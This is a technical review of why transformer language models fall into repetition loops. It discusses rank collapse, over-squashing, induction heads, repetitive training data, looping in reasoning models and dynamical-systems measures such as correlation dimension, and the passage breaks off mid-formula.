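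The assumption about position is less secure, and Barbero and colleagues themselves give an example in which it fails. If the attention scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 for one text and 0, 1, 0, 1 for the other, the absolute differences between their attention weights total 0.92 however long the texts are. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that with rotary encodings, a suitable key can make attention strongest at any chosen distance. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that rotary encodings can weaken attention with distance, but the effect is gradual and relies on dimensions that rotate slowly.

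Yona and colleagues' result makes the assumption unnecessary for a single repeated token. As n grows, the vectors after n copies and after n + 1 copies both converge to the vector for the token alone, so they converge to each other. Neither theorem implies that the vectors at different positions within a phrase loop merge. If a text alternates "yes no yes no", adding one token changes the last word, and the skip connection carries that difference forward. The limit on the prefix's weight does apply to phrase loops, because it depends only on how many tokens follow the prefix.

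### Copying tests and over-squashing

Barbero and colleagues began with failures of Gemini 1.5, a leading Google model in 2024. They asked it for the last digit of strings such as 1111…10. Once the strings reached about 300 digits, it began to answer 1 instead of 0. It did better when asked for the first digit of 0111…1. It also did better on the original task when they hinted that the last digit was not necessarily a 1, or replaced the run of ones with alternating ones and zeros. When asked to count or add up long runs of ones, it often answered 100 regardless of the true number.

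Representational collapse doesn't directly explain the copying error, because 1111…10 and 1111…11 end in different tokens. Barbero and colleagues explain it by over-squashing, a term from graph neural network research for the loss of information when many signals must pass through a bottleneck. At each layer, a token's information can stay in place or move to any later position on its way to the end of the text. In a three-layer network, the first of 300 tokens has 45,150 such routes to the last position, and the last token has one. Their theorem sets an upper limit on how much a small change to an input token can alter the final vector. The limit is a sum over all the routes, each weighted by the attention along it.

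In an extreme case, the final vector depends on nothing but the first token. Take three tokens, each of which attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens. At every layer, replace each token's vector with the midpoint between its old vector and this attention average. The final vector of the third token then contains these shares of the original three:

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
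|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 4 | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| 8 | 84% | 12% | 4% |

This is the same drift towards the first token that produces rank collapse under a causal mask. Barbero and colleagues note that many mechanisms prevent the extreme case in practice, and attention sinks probably help by slowing the mixing.

The over-squashing theorem treats the attention weights as independent of the input, a limitation that *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) also points out. In a real model, changing a digit changes its key, so a head whose query matches "0" could give a single zero much more weight than any of the ones around it. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on influence, so a higher limit for the first token doesn't prove that it has more influence. The number of routes depends on softmax, which never gives a token a weight of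 exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that does. If each token attends to at most s others, the number of routes over L layers grows with s^L instead of n^L.

Newer models have similar trouble. According to *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), frontier models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones. When Qwen3.5 had to copy strings of 300 identical characters without written reasoning, one reply ran too long, another stopped early and a third was empty. Across all lengths, it gave 69 empty replies to strings of identical characters, 43 to moderately repetitive strings and none to random ones. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tests GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on less uniform strings of 1,000 letters, which repeat a block of four to ten letters with random changes.

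*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) finds that copying breaks down suddenly. One model copied up to 420 repeated items exactly, but beyond that it left out whole blocks, making its copies 50 to 200 items short. Another copied up to 448 items exactly and then began to duplicate content.

If n copies and n + 1 copies have nearly the same vector, one would expect a model to lose count in both directions. But wrong lengths alone don't show that the vectors are nearly the same. In a string of identical characters, the neighbouring characters don't indicate how much of the string the model has already copied, so the task would be hard even if the vectors were distinct. Tokenisation also complicates the comparison because a vocabulary may have single tokens for runs of the same character.

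### Staying in a loop and leaving it

If the vector of the last copy converges, the next-token probabilities do too. Greedy decoding then keeps repeating "poem" as long as it is the most likely token in the limit.

There is evidence that repeating a sentence makes a model more likely to repeat it again. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper on repetition in pruned models (models with some weights removed), uses a text that repeats the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." Over successive copies, the model's probability for each next word of the sentence quickly rose to near certainty.

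However, when Llama 2 and several other models have to keep repeating a single word, they eventually switch to unrelated text. Nasr and colleagues first described this failure, known as repeated-token divergence, in 2023. It seems to contradict the expectation that a constant vector produces constant repetition.

The theorem, however, determines only the limiting vector, which is the vector of a word standing alone at the start of a text. The next word depends on how the trained output weights turn that vector into a prediction. The loop continues if the model predicts that the word will follow itself and ends otherwise. Few documents open with the same word twice, so for most words the theorem gives more reason to expect the loop to end than to continue forever.

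The number of copies may explain how both effects can occur in the same model. After a few dozen copies, learned copying mechanisms such as induction heads can detect the pattern and raise the probability of another copy. After hundreds or thousands, the lone-token limit could dominate. Neither paper reports an experiment that covers both stages in one model, so this remains a conjecture.

Yona and colleagues traced how the exit from repetition begins in Llama 2. The model has no direct signal for absolute position, so its first attention layer has to identify the start of the text in another way. The heads in this layer attend more strongly to other tokens than to the one whose query they are using. The first token has no other token to attend to, so it attends to itself, which gives it a distinctive vector. One or two neurons in an early MLP layer respond to this vector by adding very large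 values to it, which turns the first token into an attention sink.

In a long run of copies, a token can also attend to almost nothing but copies of itself. The same neurons then respond to the copies and create sinks throughout the text. When Yona and colleagues set the output of these neurons to zero, the vectors of the first token and of the copies both became much shorter. Holding one such neuron at its normal value for every position after the first reduced the divergence in the examples they give and changed scores on five standard tests by less than two points. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to the failure, although Yona and colleagues show few examples of the output.

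The number of copies needed to create sinks ranged from 450 in a Llama 1 model to 4,000 in a Llama 3 model, and some words, such as "dust", created none in Llama 2. The theorem applies to every word, so these words would presumably create sinks with more copies than were tested. The way the first layer identifies the start of a text appeared only in Llama 2. The other models had similar neurons, but what activates them may differ.

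A model that leaves one loop can get stuck in another. In one example, Llama 1 moved from "poem" to "poetry" and "rhymes", then got stuck on "rhyming". In another, it began a passage about the United States in the nineteenth century and soon repeated the same few sentences about growth and social change. The lone-token limit helps explain why the model left the first loop, but not why it entered the second.

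The unrelated text can also include passages a model has memorised from its training data, so the failure matters for privacy and security. Yona and colleagues do not explain how the extra sinks lead to memorised text.

### Attention that favours frequent tokens

Another line of work tries to derive repetition by comparing text generation with a Markov chain, a random process in which each state, here a word, depends only on the previous one. *From Self-Attention to Markov Models* (Ildiz, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a simplified transformer with one layer, a single attention head and no MLP comes close to this. It generates each token with a probability equal to the total attention that token receives.

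The attention on one occurrence of token j depends only on j and on the latest token, i. If j occurs ten times, it receives ten times as much attention in total. The probability that j comes next is therefore

m_j · π_ij / (sum of m_k · π_ik over all tokens k)

where π_ij is the probability of moving from i to j in an ordinary Markov chain, and m_j is the share of the text so far that consists of token j. Since m depends on the whole text, the process isn't a Markov chain, as Ildiz and colleagues stress. They call it a context-conditioned Markov chain.

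Frequent tokens become more frequent in this model. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and the underlying chain chooses B with probability 0.4 whatever came before. If the text so far is half B, the next token is B with probability 0.4. If B's share has dropped to 20%, the probability is

0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

The probability is always below B's current share, so the share tends to keep falling. Ildiz and colleagues prove for this two-token case that A eventually takes over. With these numbers, B's expected share after t tokens falls below 1/t^(1/3) once t is large enough. This bound is 10% at 1,000 tokens and 1% at a million, so the takeover is slow, and B never disappears. In simulations with six tokens, one token came to dominate within 500 steps. When no token could follow itself, two tokens dominated.

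The mathematics is exact, but its assumptions are far from real models. The assumed model can write only tokens that already occur in its text. Its vectors also need at least as many coordinates as the vocabulary has tokens, so that each token's score depends on that token alone. The vectors in gpt-oss-120b would need about 70 times as many coordinates as they have.

The only evidence from a real language model is one GPT-2 answer to the question "What is a large language model?" The answer repeats a sentence that begins "A language should be able to represent the language in a way". In each copy, "should" has to follow the first "language" and "in" the second. In a long loop, "should" and "in" are equally frequent, so the formula gives nearly the same ratio of their probabilities at both places. Likewise, "the" has to be followed once by "language" and once by "rules". Even with the most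 favourable probabilities, the simplified transformer would have at most a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four choices right in one copy, and less than a one in a trillion chance of doing so in ten copies in a row.

Ildiz and colleagues also extend the model with positional encodings. In principle, a head that always attended a fixed distance back could copy a loop of the right length. But this copying relies on position, whereas the original explanation for repetition was the growing frequency of common words.

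### Predicting from the current token alone

Xu and Fang (2026) derive a first-order Markov chain from a transformer of any depth in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*. Their argument starts with what softmax does to a long stream of random inputs. Suppose the inputs are single numbers that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4. Weighting each number x by e^(x/2) favours large numbers and moves the average from 0 to 2, which is the variance times the 1/2 in the exponent. If the stream is long enough, the order of the numbers and the value of any single number make no difference to this weighted average.

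Attention does the same with vectors. The current token's query sets the direction of the weighting, and the covariance matrix of the inputs replaces the variance. In the limit of a long text, a head's output depends on the current token and this covariance, but no longer on individual earlier tokens. Xu and Fang extend the result through all layers and find that its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the length of the text. The last layer's vector becomes a fixed function of the current token, so generation approaches a Markov chain. They interpret repetition loops as states or short cycles that attract this chain. They also use the term mode collapse, but the chain describes successive tokens within a single output.

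The chain has difficulty reproducing ordinary verbatim loops. Suppose a model keeps repeating "Great art is rare, so treat old art as treasure." The word "art" is followed once by "is" and once by "as", and a chain that conditions only on "art" has no information about which comes next. If it produces "is" with probability p, it gets both continuations right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most one quarter. Ten correct copies in a row would therefore occur at most about once in a million attempts. Under greedy decoding, the chain would produce the same word after "art" every time and might enter a different loop, such as "art is rare, so treat old art is rare, so treat old art".

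A greedy chain can't produce a loop in which the same token has two different successors. Real loops often contain such tokens. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B wrote the loop "the word is the pair sorted", in which "the" is followed first by "word" and then by "pair".

Xu and Fang could reply that their theorem doesn't apply to a text that has already begun to loop. It assumes strong mixing, meaning that tokens far apart are almost independent, but in a perfect loop the current position determines every later token. The theorem also requires the inputs to vary in every direction of the vector space. The example about art has only about a dozen distinct tokens, so its inputs can vary in only about a dozen directions. But this defence limits what the theory can explain. It might describe how a model approaches a loop, but its assumptions no longer hold once the loop has formed.

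Even ordinary text doesn't meet the assumptions exactly. The theorem requires the inputs to have an elliptical distribution, a stretched version of one that looks the same in every direction. A finite vocabulary gives only finitely many starting vectors, which can't have such a distribution when they have many coordinates. The theorem also requires the standard deviation of the attention scores to be at most one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest over 4,000 tokens would then be at most about 7. The average Gemma heads measured by Veličković and colleagues are within that limit. The sharpest heads, which are most able to pick out a particular earlier token, are well above it, with gaps of 14.78 in the smaller model and 32.74 in the larger.

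Trained models clearly retain such details. Frontier models can copy a long random string, which requires continuing the same character differently in different places. Xu and Fang tested their formulas only on synthetic vectors, using attention heads with random or hand-set weights. They report no comparison with a trained language model and no test of whether their chain reproduces a loop from such a model.

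## Learned causes of repetition loops

Most researchers who study repetition loops look for the cause in training. Their experiments also test signal-propagation theory, whose predictions depend only on the architecture, the size of the initial weights and the input. If two networks share all three but loop at different rates after training on different data, the theory can't explain the difference.

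### Likely text and well-connected words

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys et al., 2019) gave the first full description of the problem. It compared the output of several decoding methods with human writing and found that methods that search for the most probable text produce dull, repetitive text. People regularly choose words to which a model assigns low probability. Sampling from all possible words, however, picks implausible words too often, because together they hold a substantial share of the probability. The paper introduced nucleus sampling, which cuts off this low-probability tail. These results explain why greedy decoding exposes loops, but not why a model assigns such high probability to a repeated sentence.

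*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) attributes repetition to words that are likely to follow too many other words. It treats generation as a Markov chain and defines a word's inflow as the sum of its probabilities of following each word in the vocabulary. The average inflow is one, because the probabilities of the words that can follow any given word add up to one. If "the" follows every word in a 1,000-word vocabulary with probability 0.3, its inflow is 300. The probability that "the" appears again two steps later is then 0.3, compared with about 0.001 for a word with average inflow. The paper proposes merging pairs that end in a high-inflow word, such as "of the", into single words.

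High inflow makes words recur, but a Markov chain can't reliably repeat a phrase in which one word has two different successors. Inflow also depends on the statistics of the training text. An untrained model doesn't systematically favour "the", so random-weight theory can't predict which words will have high inflow.

### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted the texts in each of five datasets by their share of repeated two-word sequences, divided them into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. In every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text also generated more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

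Repetitive passages in the training data are often well written. For example, one Wikipedia passage describes how many "rows" of "buttons in groups" different generals wore on their coats. Given the start of this passage, a model trained on Wikipedia began to repeat that the Army "was not aware of the Army's role in the conflict".

All six networks for a dataset had the same architecture, so signal-propagation theory would predict the same behaviour for all of them. But repetitive texts may differ from others in subject or style, so sorting alone doesn't prove that repetition is the cause. Li and colleagues therefore trained on complete datasets while randomly hiding repeated word sequences from attention, so that the model had to predict the next word without the earlier copies. This substantially reduced repetition in its output even though the training texts were the same, which suggests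 that loops depend on what a model learns to do with repeated words.

They also fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on different sets of instructions and answers. The table gives the share of repeated two-word sequences.

| Fine-tuning data | In the data | In generated text |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca, a general instruction set | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca plus Wikipedia-based examples | 9.7% | 41.6% |
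| Wikipedia-based examples | 10.3% | 54.1% |

The four versions share an architecture and pretrained weights, so the differences must come from the fine-tuning data. The two kinds of examples differ in more than repetition, but the result supports the idea that chat models loop less partly because their training answers contain little repetition.

The high-inflow remedy may work for the same reason. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) reports that merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repetitive worked as well as merging all the high-inflow pairs, but merging the same number of randomly selected pairs did not.

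### How repetition makes itself more likely

A sentence becomes more probable each time it appears in the context. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured this self-reinforcement and found it strongest for sentences that already had high probability under the model, such as those from Wikipedia and books. Their probability rose faster and levelled off near its maximum after a few copies. Greedy decoding tends to generate likely sentences, and therefore the ones that reinforce themselves most.

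Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurement to 200 copies of a sentence in eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. By the 200th copy, the typical next token had a probability between 99.75% and more than 99.99999%, depending on the model, and in most models this probability was still rising slowly. Llama 2 eventually leaves a loop of a single repeated word, but these models showed no sign of leaving the loop, although repeated sentences may behave differently from repeated words.

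Common sampling settings can then make a loop inescapable. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 leaves only one candidate once the loop's next token reaches that probability. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. Unrestricted sampling would complete another copy with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 and soon leave the loop, but nucleus sampling would complete it every time. At this threshold, 71% to 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model, were inescapable throughout the last ten of the 200 copies, compared with none under unrestricted sampling.

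An untrained network would also give repeated words a growing share of its attention. But self-reinforcement requires the right word to become more likely at each position, and there is no reason to expect that from random weights.

### Copying with induction heads

Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, are the usual explanation for this growing preference. These attention heads continue a pattern found earlier in the text. For example, if the text so far is "the cat sat the cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely to come next.

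1. In an early layer, another head lets each token attend to the token just before it and adds information about that token to the vector. The vector for "sat" now records that "cat" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the latest token, "cat". This query matches the keys of tokens that have followed "cat", so the head attends to "sat".
3. The head's value and output weights convert this into a higher score for "sat" as the next token.

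Once the model has written "sat", the same steps lead to "the", then to "cat" again. Each completed copy gives the head another place to copy from. Suppose 100 other tokens precede the copies and a matching token scores 3 points higher than any other. The matching token then gets about 20 times the weight. The head's attention on the correct next word is 16% with one copy of the three-word phrase, 48% with five copies, and 74% with twenty.

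Copying can also continue the loop "the word is the pair sorted", in which two different words follow "the". If the early head records the previous two tokens instead of one, the model can copy "pair" after "is the" and "word" after "sorted the".

Training rewards this behaviour because ordinary text repeats itself. If a rare surname has followed a first name once, it will probably follow that name again. Hiding repeated sequences during training removes much of this reward, which may be why Li and colleagues' method works.

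With random weights, queries don't favor any particular keys, and nothing coordinates the two heads. Signal-propagation theory can still help predict whether such heads will form, because rank collapse shrinks the gradients that train queries and keys. Severe rank collapse should therefore make phrase loops less likely, since it would keep the model from learning to copy.

### Evidence for more than one mechanism

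Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether all loops arise in the same way. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and used greedy decoding, which led to repetition in 82% of cases. For each loop, they wrote a second prompt containing only two copies of the repeated passage. Both prompts produced the same loop, so any difference inside the model had to come from how the loop arose.

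In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, two attention heads promoted the loop after both natural and copied prompts. Their effect was strongest once the context contained about two copies of the repeated text, as expected of heads that copy. A third head promoted the loop only after the natural prompt, and a fourth only after the copied one. The model was confident from the start after natural prompts, but its confidence started low and rose after copied prompts.

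The difference in confidence is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. Mahaut and Franzon kept only the natural prompts that led to loops, and many of the copied passages start mid-sentence, which makes them hard to predict. The differences between heads are more informative, but they show only which words each head's output favours. Switching the heads off would test whether the loops depend on them.

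Single neurons in the MLPs also contribute to repetition loops. Hiraoka and Inui identified repetition neurons, whose activity grows with each repetition, and showed that intervening on them can change the probability of repeated tokens. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead changed the weights permanently and examined complete answers. They studied four models from Google's Gemma 4 family, which often loop when asked for long factual lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for each of the remaining 41.

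Reversing the sign of one neuron's output in the eleventh layer of E2B eliminated all 13 loops among the 128 answers used to choose the edit. On 96 new answers, it reduced loops only from six to four, preventing five and causing three. The model also ended fewer answers by itself, 81 instead of 90. Changing a second neuron as well reduced the loops from six to one, but the model's lists became less complete.

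The edits needed for the other models ranged from three neurons to 1,062. Across all four models, the number of new answers that looped fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. In the comparison below of the two middle-sized models, the chosen edit worked better than all five random edits of the same size in E4B, but no better than some of them in the 26-billion-parameter model.

The method for finding important neurons was also unstable. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated it on other looping answers, it never again ranked the originally chosen layer first. In the larger models, the edits often replaced exact repetition with endless self-correction, because the edits couldn't supply the missing facts. One model's output included "I am looping" and kept returning to the title of a television episode.

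The experiments show that a few neurons can influence loops but don't reveal a general loop circuit. Random-weight theory treats all neurons in a layer as statistically identical, so it could not have identified those neurons.

### Why reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on competition mathematics at six temperatures from 0 to 1, sampling 20 responses per problem at each temperature. All nine looped under greedy decoding, and loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures. The table compares models of the same size and essentially the same Qwen2.5 architecture under greedy decoding.

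| Parameters | Trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 | OpenThinker3 or its teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 76% | 30% |
| 7 billion | 49% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 37% | 4% (QwQ-32B) |

The difference between the models in each row is their training. The two OpenThinker3 models learned from QwQ-32B's answers, while QwQ-32B itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Signal-propagation theory does not explain the ninefold difference in looping between the two largest models. Phi-4, an ordinary assistant, hardly looped, but its reasoning version looped in 43% of responses. After a little reinforcement learning was added, that rate was almost unchanged, at 45%.

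OpenThinker3-1.5B loops far more than its teacher. Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in learning, because a model that had learned the teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop at the same rate. Reasoning examples contain many steps that restate a fact, check a result or start again. Such steps can lead a model back to where it was, but they don't explain why the student loops more than the teacher.

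They tested this on the letter-pairing problem by cutting off the small model's answer just before its final loop and having each model continue from there five times. The small model looped every time, and the teacher never did. They also sampled 50 longer continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the small model's contained a key insight. The test shows that the text alone didn't force a loop, but it doesn't rule out an architectural cause, because the models differ in size.

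Learning errors can cause loops when the right next step is hard to learn. Suppose the training examples take the right step 70% of the time and restate a known fact 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the right step from four wrong ones, its best prediction gives each of the five a probability of 14%. Restating the fact keeps its 30%, so greedy decoding chooses it. The same choice then recurs, which can produce a loop.

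Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a small transformer that had to find its way through a graph. Each path led from a start point to a junction with five branches, only one of which reached the goal. In the training examples, a walker moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. When the branches were long, the model couldn't learn which one to take. Under greedy decoding, it mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. With shorter branches, it learned the right choice and the loops disappeared. Harder problems usually caused more loops in real models too. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at hard problems and 13% of attempts at easy ones.

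Loops can also arise when no step is hard. In another version of the task, the training examples chose among the five branches at random and returned to the start after a wrong choice. The trained model slightly preferred some branches, and it ranked the same branch first on 80% of successive visits to the junction. With greedy decoding, it therefore repeated its mistakes and reached the goal only 44% of the time, compared with about 99% with random sampling. Making the training examples slightly favor unvisited branches eliminated the greedy loops.

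Signal-propagation theory comes closest to a useful prediction here, because it describes how similarly a network represents similar inputs. Two visits to the same junction are similar inputs, so a network that gives them similar vectors will tend to repeat its errors. However, Pipis and colleagues don't derive this repetition of errors from the theory, and a calculation based only on initial weights couldn't predict the effect of changing the training examples.

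Training data also produced self-reinforcement. When one in a thousand training examples was an endless loop between the start and the junction, the probability that the trained model assigned to returning to the start kept rising as its own loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. These results come from corrected experiments, because the original training had mistakenly left filler tokens visible to the model.

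Higher temperatures help a model escape repetition loops but don't correct what it has learned. In a version of the graph task that included some exploration, the model took an average of 67 steps at a temperature of 1, while a perfect learner would need 25.

### Attention and internal vectors during a loop

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens inside reasoning models before and during a loop. The study used 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as logic puzzles and long divisions to hundreds of decimal places. Some loops repeated digits and others repeated whole statements.

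Statement loops usually began when the model stopped producing new ideas. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent and received more attention. The model then rephrased the same few ideas before repeating them word for word. During the repetition, attention went mostly to the first tokens, which act as attention sinks, and to the most recent 128 tokens. As copies of the repeated text filled those 128 tokens, they received even more attention, and uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero.

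Duan and colleagues also found that after several copies, the vector of a word such as "But" had a cosine similarity close to 1 with its vector in the previous copy. They call this "state collapse", but it is the selective similarity that a phrase loop requires, not rank collapse.

One could have predicted some of this from the theory of repeated contexts, but the theory applies only after the loop has started and doesn't explain the circular thoughts that come before. A simple monitor based on the last layer's vectors could often detect those thoughts. It warned of 64% to 76% of statement loops, typically about 40 sentences ahead, but it also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal answers.

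These measurements don't prove that attention to the copies keeps the loop going. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LoopGuard* by deleting the repeated text from the model's stored keys and values as soon as a loop appeared. The share of outputs with loops fell by more than 90 percentage points. This is good evidence that loops depend on access to the copies, but it doesn't show why, because deleting them both leaves induction heads less to copy and restores the weight that the original instructions had lost to the copies.

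### How common loops are in current models

Loop rates depend strongly on the task. Chen and Wang found that five open models, each at its default sampling settings, looped in 1% to 34% of outputs when asked for structured text such as tables, lists or computer-readable records. For ordinary prose, the rates were 0% for Qwen3-4B and 7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four Gemma 4 models looped in about 10% of answers to the original eight list prompts, but never on two new prompts for the US states and the chemical elements.

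Duan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading closed models from 2025, looped in about 5% of their reasoning answers on the problems designed to provoke loops. Almost all of the loops were digit loops, and neither model looped on the 2025 competition problems. Newer closed models may behave differently.

They also found no clear relation between model size and loops, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. Separating the two kinds of loop largely resolves the disagreement:

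| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

Statement loops became rarer as model size increased in both families, while digit loops showed no consistent trend. The competition problems that Pipis and colleagues used mostly require arguments, so they probably produced more statement loops.

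Removing layers from a trained model tests more directly whether depth causes loops. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, an unpruned Llama model fell into repetition in 26.6% of its greedy outputs. After the researchers removed entire layers and fine-tuned the remaining model, the rate rose to 63.7%. Rank collapse grows with depth, so if it were the main cause, a shallower model should loop less. Keeping all the layers but making them narrower raised the rate almost as much, to 63.1%, which suggests the damage to what the model had learned matters more than its depth.

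## Text generation as a dynamical system

Rank collapse happens across the layers of a single forward pass, while a repetition loop develops over many passes as the model generates tokens. Several physics-style theories therefore set the layers aside and treat text generation as a dynamical system, a rule that turns the current state into the next one. They study whether the state settles, cycles or keeps wandering when the rule is applied repeatedly.

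### Layer time and generation time

Farid describes both the pass through the layers and the generation of text as dynamical systems. In layer time, the state consists of the vectors of all tokens, and the process stops after a fixed number of layers. In generation time, the state is the whole text so far, and each step runs through all the layers to add one token. Since the text only grows, the state never recurs exactly, so a repetition loop is a cycle only in the most recent tokens.

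Trained GPT-2 falls into loops when it generates text at low temperatures, although its token vectors hardly become more alike from layer to layer. Farid measured how closely these vectors align at each layer, on a scale where 1 means that they all point in the same direction. In the trained model, alignment started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. With random weights, it rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the theory of rank collapse predicts.

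How long a loop lasts depends on the scores of the competing tokens. Suppose the loop's next token always has the highest score, and let Δ be the smallest gap between it and any alternative within one copy of the phrase. At low temperature, the chance of leaving the loop during that copy is approximately

m · e^(−Δ/T)

where m is the number of alternatives with this smallest gap. Chemical reaction rates depend on temperature in the same way, with an energy barrier in place of Δ. For m = 1 and Δ = 5, the chance is 0.7% per copy at T = 1 and 0.005% at T = 0.5.

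This formula follows from the softmax, so confirming it in GPT-2 reveals little about language models. It is more informative that the gap grows over the first copies of a loop and then levels off, as Farid found in GPT-2 and Pythia. With a constant gap, a loop has an even chance of surviving N copies at

T = Δ / ln(mN / ln 2)

For the same m and Δ, this temperature is about 1.0 for 100 copies and 0.69 for 1,000. So a temperature that seems too low to break a loop may break it in a longer output. But the theory doesn't predict the gap, which depends on what the model has learned and on the text it has written.

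### A toy system with feedback from its history

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, propose a more general cause. They argue that a model loops when its internal state becomes confined to a small, low-dimensional region. They use the term "mode collapse" for repetition loops and loss of variety within a single output.

Their toy system is a point moving in a plane. At each step it picks one of several maps at random, half of which pull it to the left and half to the right. The probability of picking map i is proportional to

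exp(M · gᵢ / β)

where gᵢ is −1 for the left-hand maps and 1 for the right-hand ones, M is the average of all past horizontal positions, and β acts as a temperature. A point that has spent more time on the right is therefore more likely to be pulled to the right again.

A simpler version in one dimension shows why there is a critical temperature. Suppose each step halves the position and then adds or subtracts 0.5. If the past average stays near M, later positions average tanh(M/β). At β = 2, a past average of 0.2 leads to later positions averaging 0.10, so the bias fades. At β = 0.5, it leads to 0.38, so the bias grows until M settles near 0.96, where 98% of steps add 0.5. The critical temperature is β = 1, because tanh(M/β) is close to M/β when M is small. The same equation describes how a simple model of a magnet becomes magnetised as it cools.

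Du and Tanaka-Ishii found that multiplying M by 0.9999 at every step was enough to free a trapped point. Such weak damping probably works because each new position changes the average by only about 1/t after t steps, so by step 10,000 the damping is about as strong as a new position's influence. A transformer's attention doesn't take a fixed average over its history, so this result doesn't indicate how much damping a language model would need.

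Du and Tanaka-Ishii say they did not derive the toy system from the transformer. They use it only to illustrate how a small bias in the past can reinforce itself. After a point is trapped, the system still selects at random among half of the maps, so its behavior resembles a text stuck on one subject more than a phrase repeated word for word.

### Measuring the dimension of a text

To look for similar confinement in language models, Du and Tanaka-Ishii use the correlation dimension, which physicists developed to study chaotic systems. Let C(ε) be the share of all pairs of states that lie less than ε apart. The correlation dimension is the exponent d in

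C(ε) ∝ ε^d

for small ε. For points spread evenly along a line, halving ε halves the number of close pairs, so d = 1. On a flat surface it leaves a quarter of them, so d = 2. If a system cycles exactly through 20 states, about 5% of pairs coincide however small ε is, so d = 0.

The state at each step is the vector of log-probabilities for every next token. To save computation, Du and Tanaka-Ishii sum the log-probabilities within 10,000 groups, and they estimate the dimension d from distances between 500 and 1,200. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the dimension fell as the output grew longer. It fell further at low temperatures, where exact loops were also more common.

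This agreement between loops and low dimension is partly circular. When a text repeats a phrase, the model makes nearly the same predictions at the same points in each copy, so the log-probability vectors repeat too. Any loop would then produce low dimension, whatever caused the loop.

*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, supports this objection. They had Falcon3-10B read texts that GPT-4o had made repetitive on purpose. The average correlation dimension was 3.80 for these texts and 5.04 for normal answers. Falcon3 didn't write the repetitive texts, so its own dynamics can't have caused the repetition.

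Correlation dimension captures more than repeated words. When the researchers rewrote Japanese novels in a purely phonetic script, a count of repeated two-token sequences changed by 30% on average, while the dimension changed by only 6%. In the 2026 experiments, the dimension also fell when they continually adjusted the temperature to keep the uncertainty about the next token constant. Some of these outputs contained few exact loops but kept reusing a sentence template or returning to the same idea, so the dimension can detect repetition that word counts miss. However, repeated ideas can also produce similar predictions, so the question of cause remains open.

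A fall in dimension before the text begins to repeat would be better evidence. In one example run, the dimension dropped sharply, while the share of distinct two-token sequences declined only after the repetition was explicit. One run can't establish the order of events in general, especially because a text can repeat its ideas before it repeats its exact words.

### Damping the stored values

The intervention in the 2026 paper is stronger evidence, because it changes the model's state directly. During generation, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Du and Tanaka-Ishii search the stored values in each attention head for directions that persist from token to token. If aₜ is the component of token t's value vector along a direction, after subtracting its average over time, they measure persistence by

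λ = average of aₜ · aₜ₊₁ / average of aₜ²

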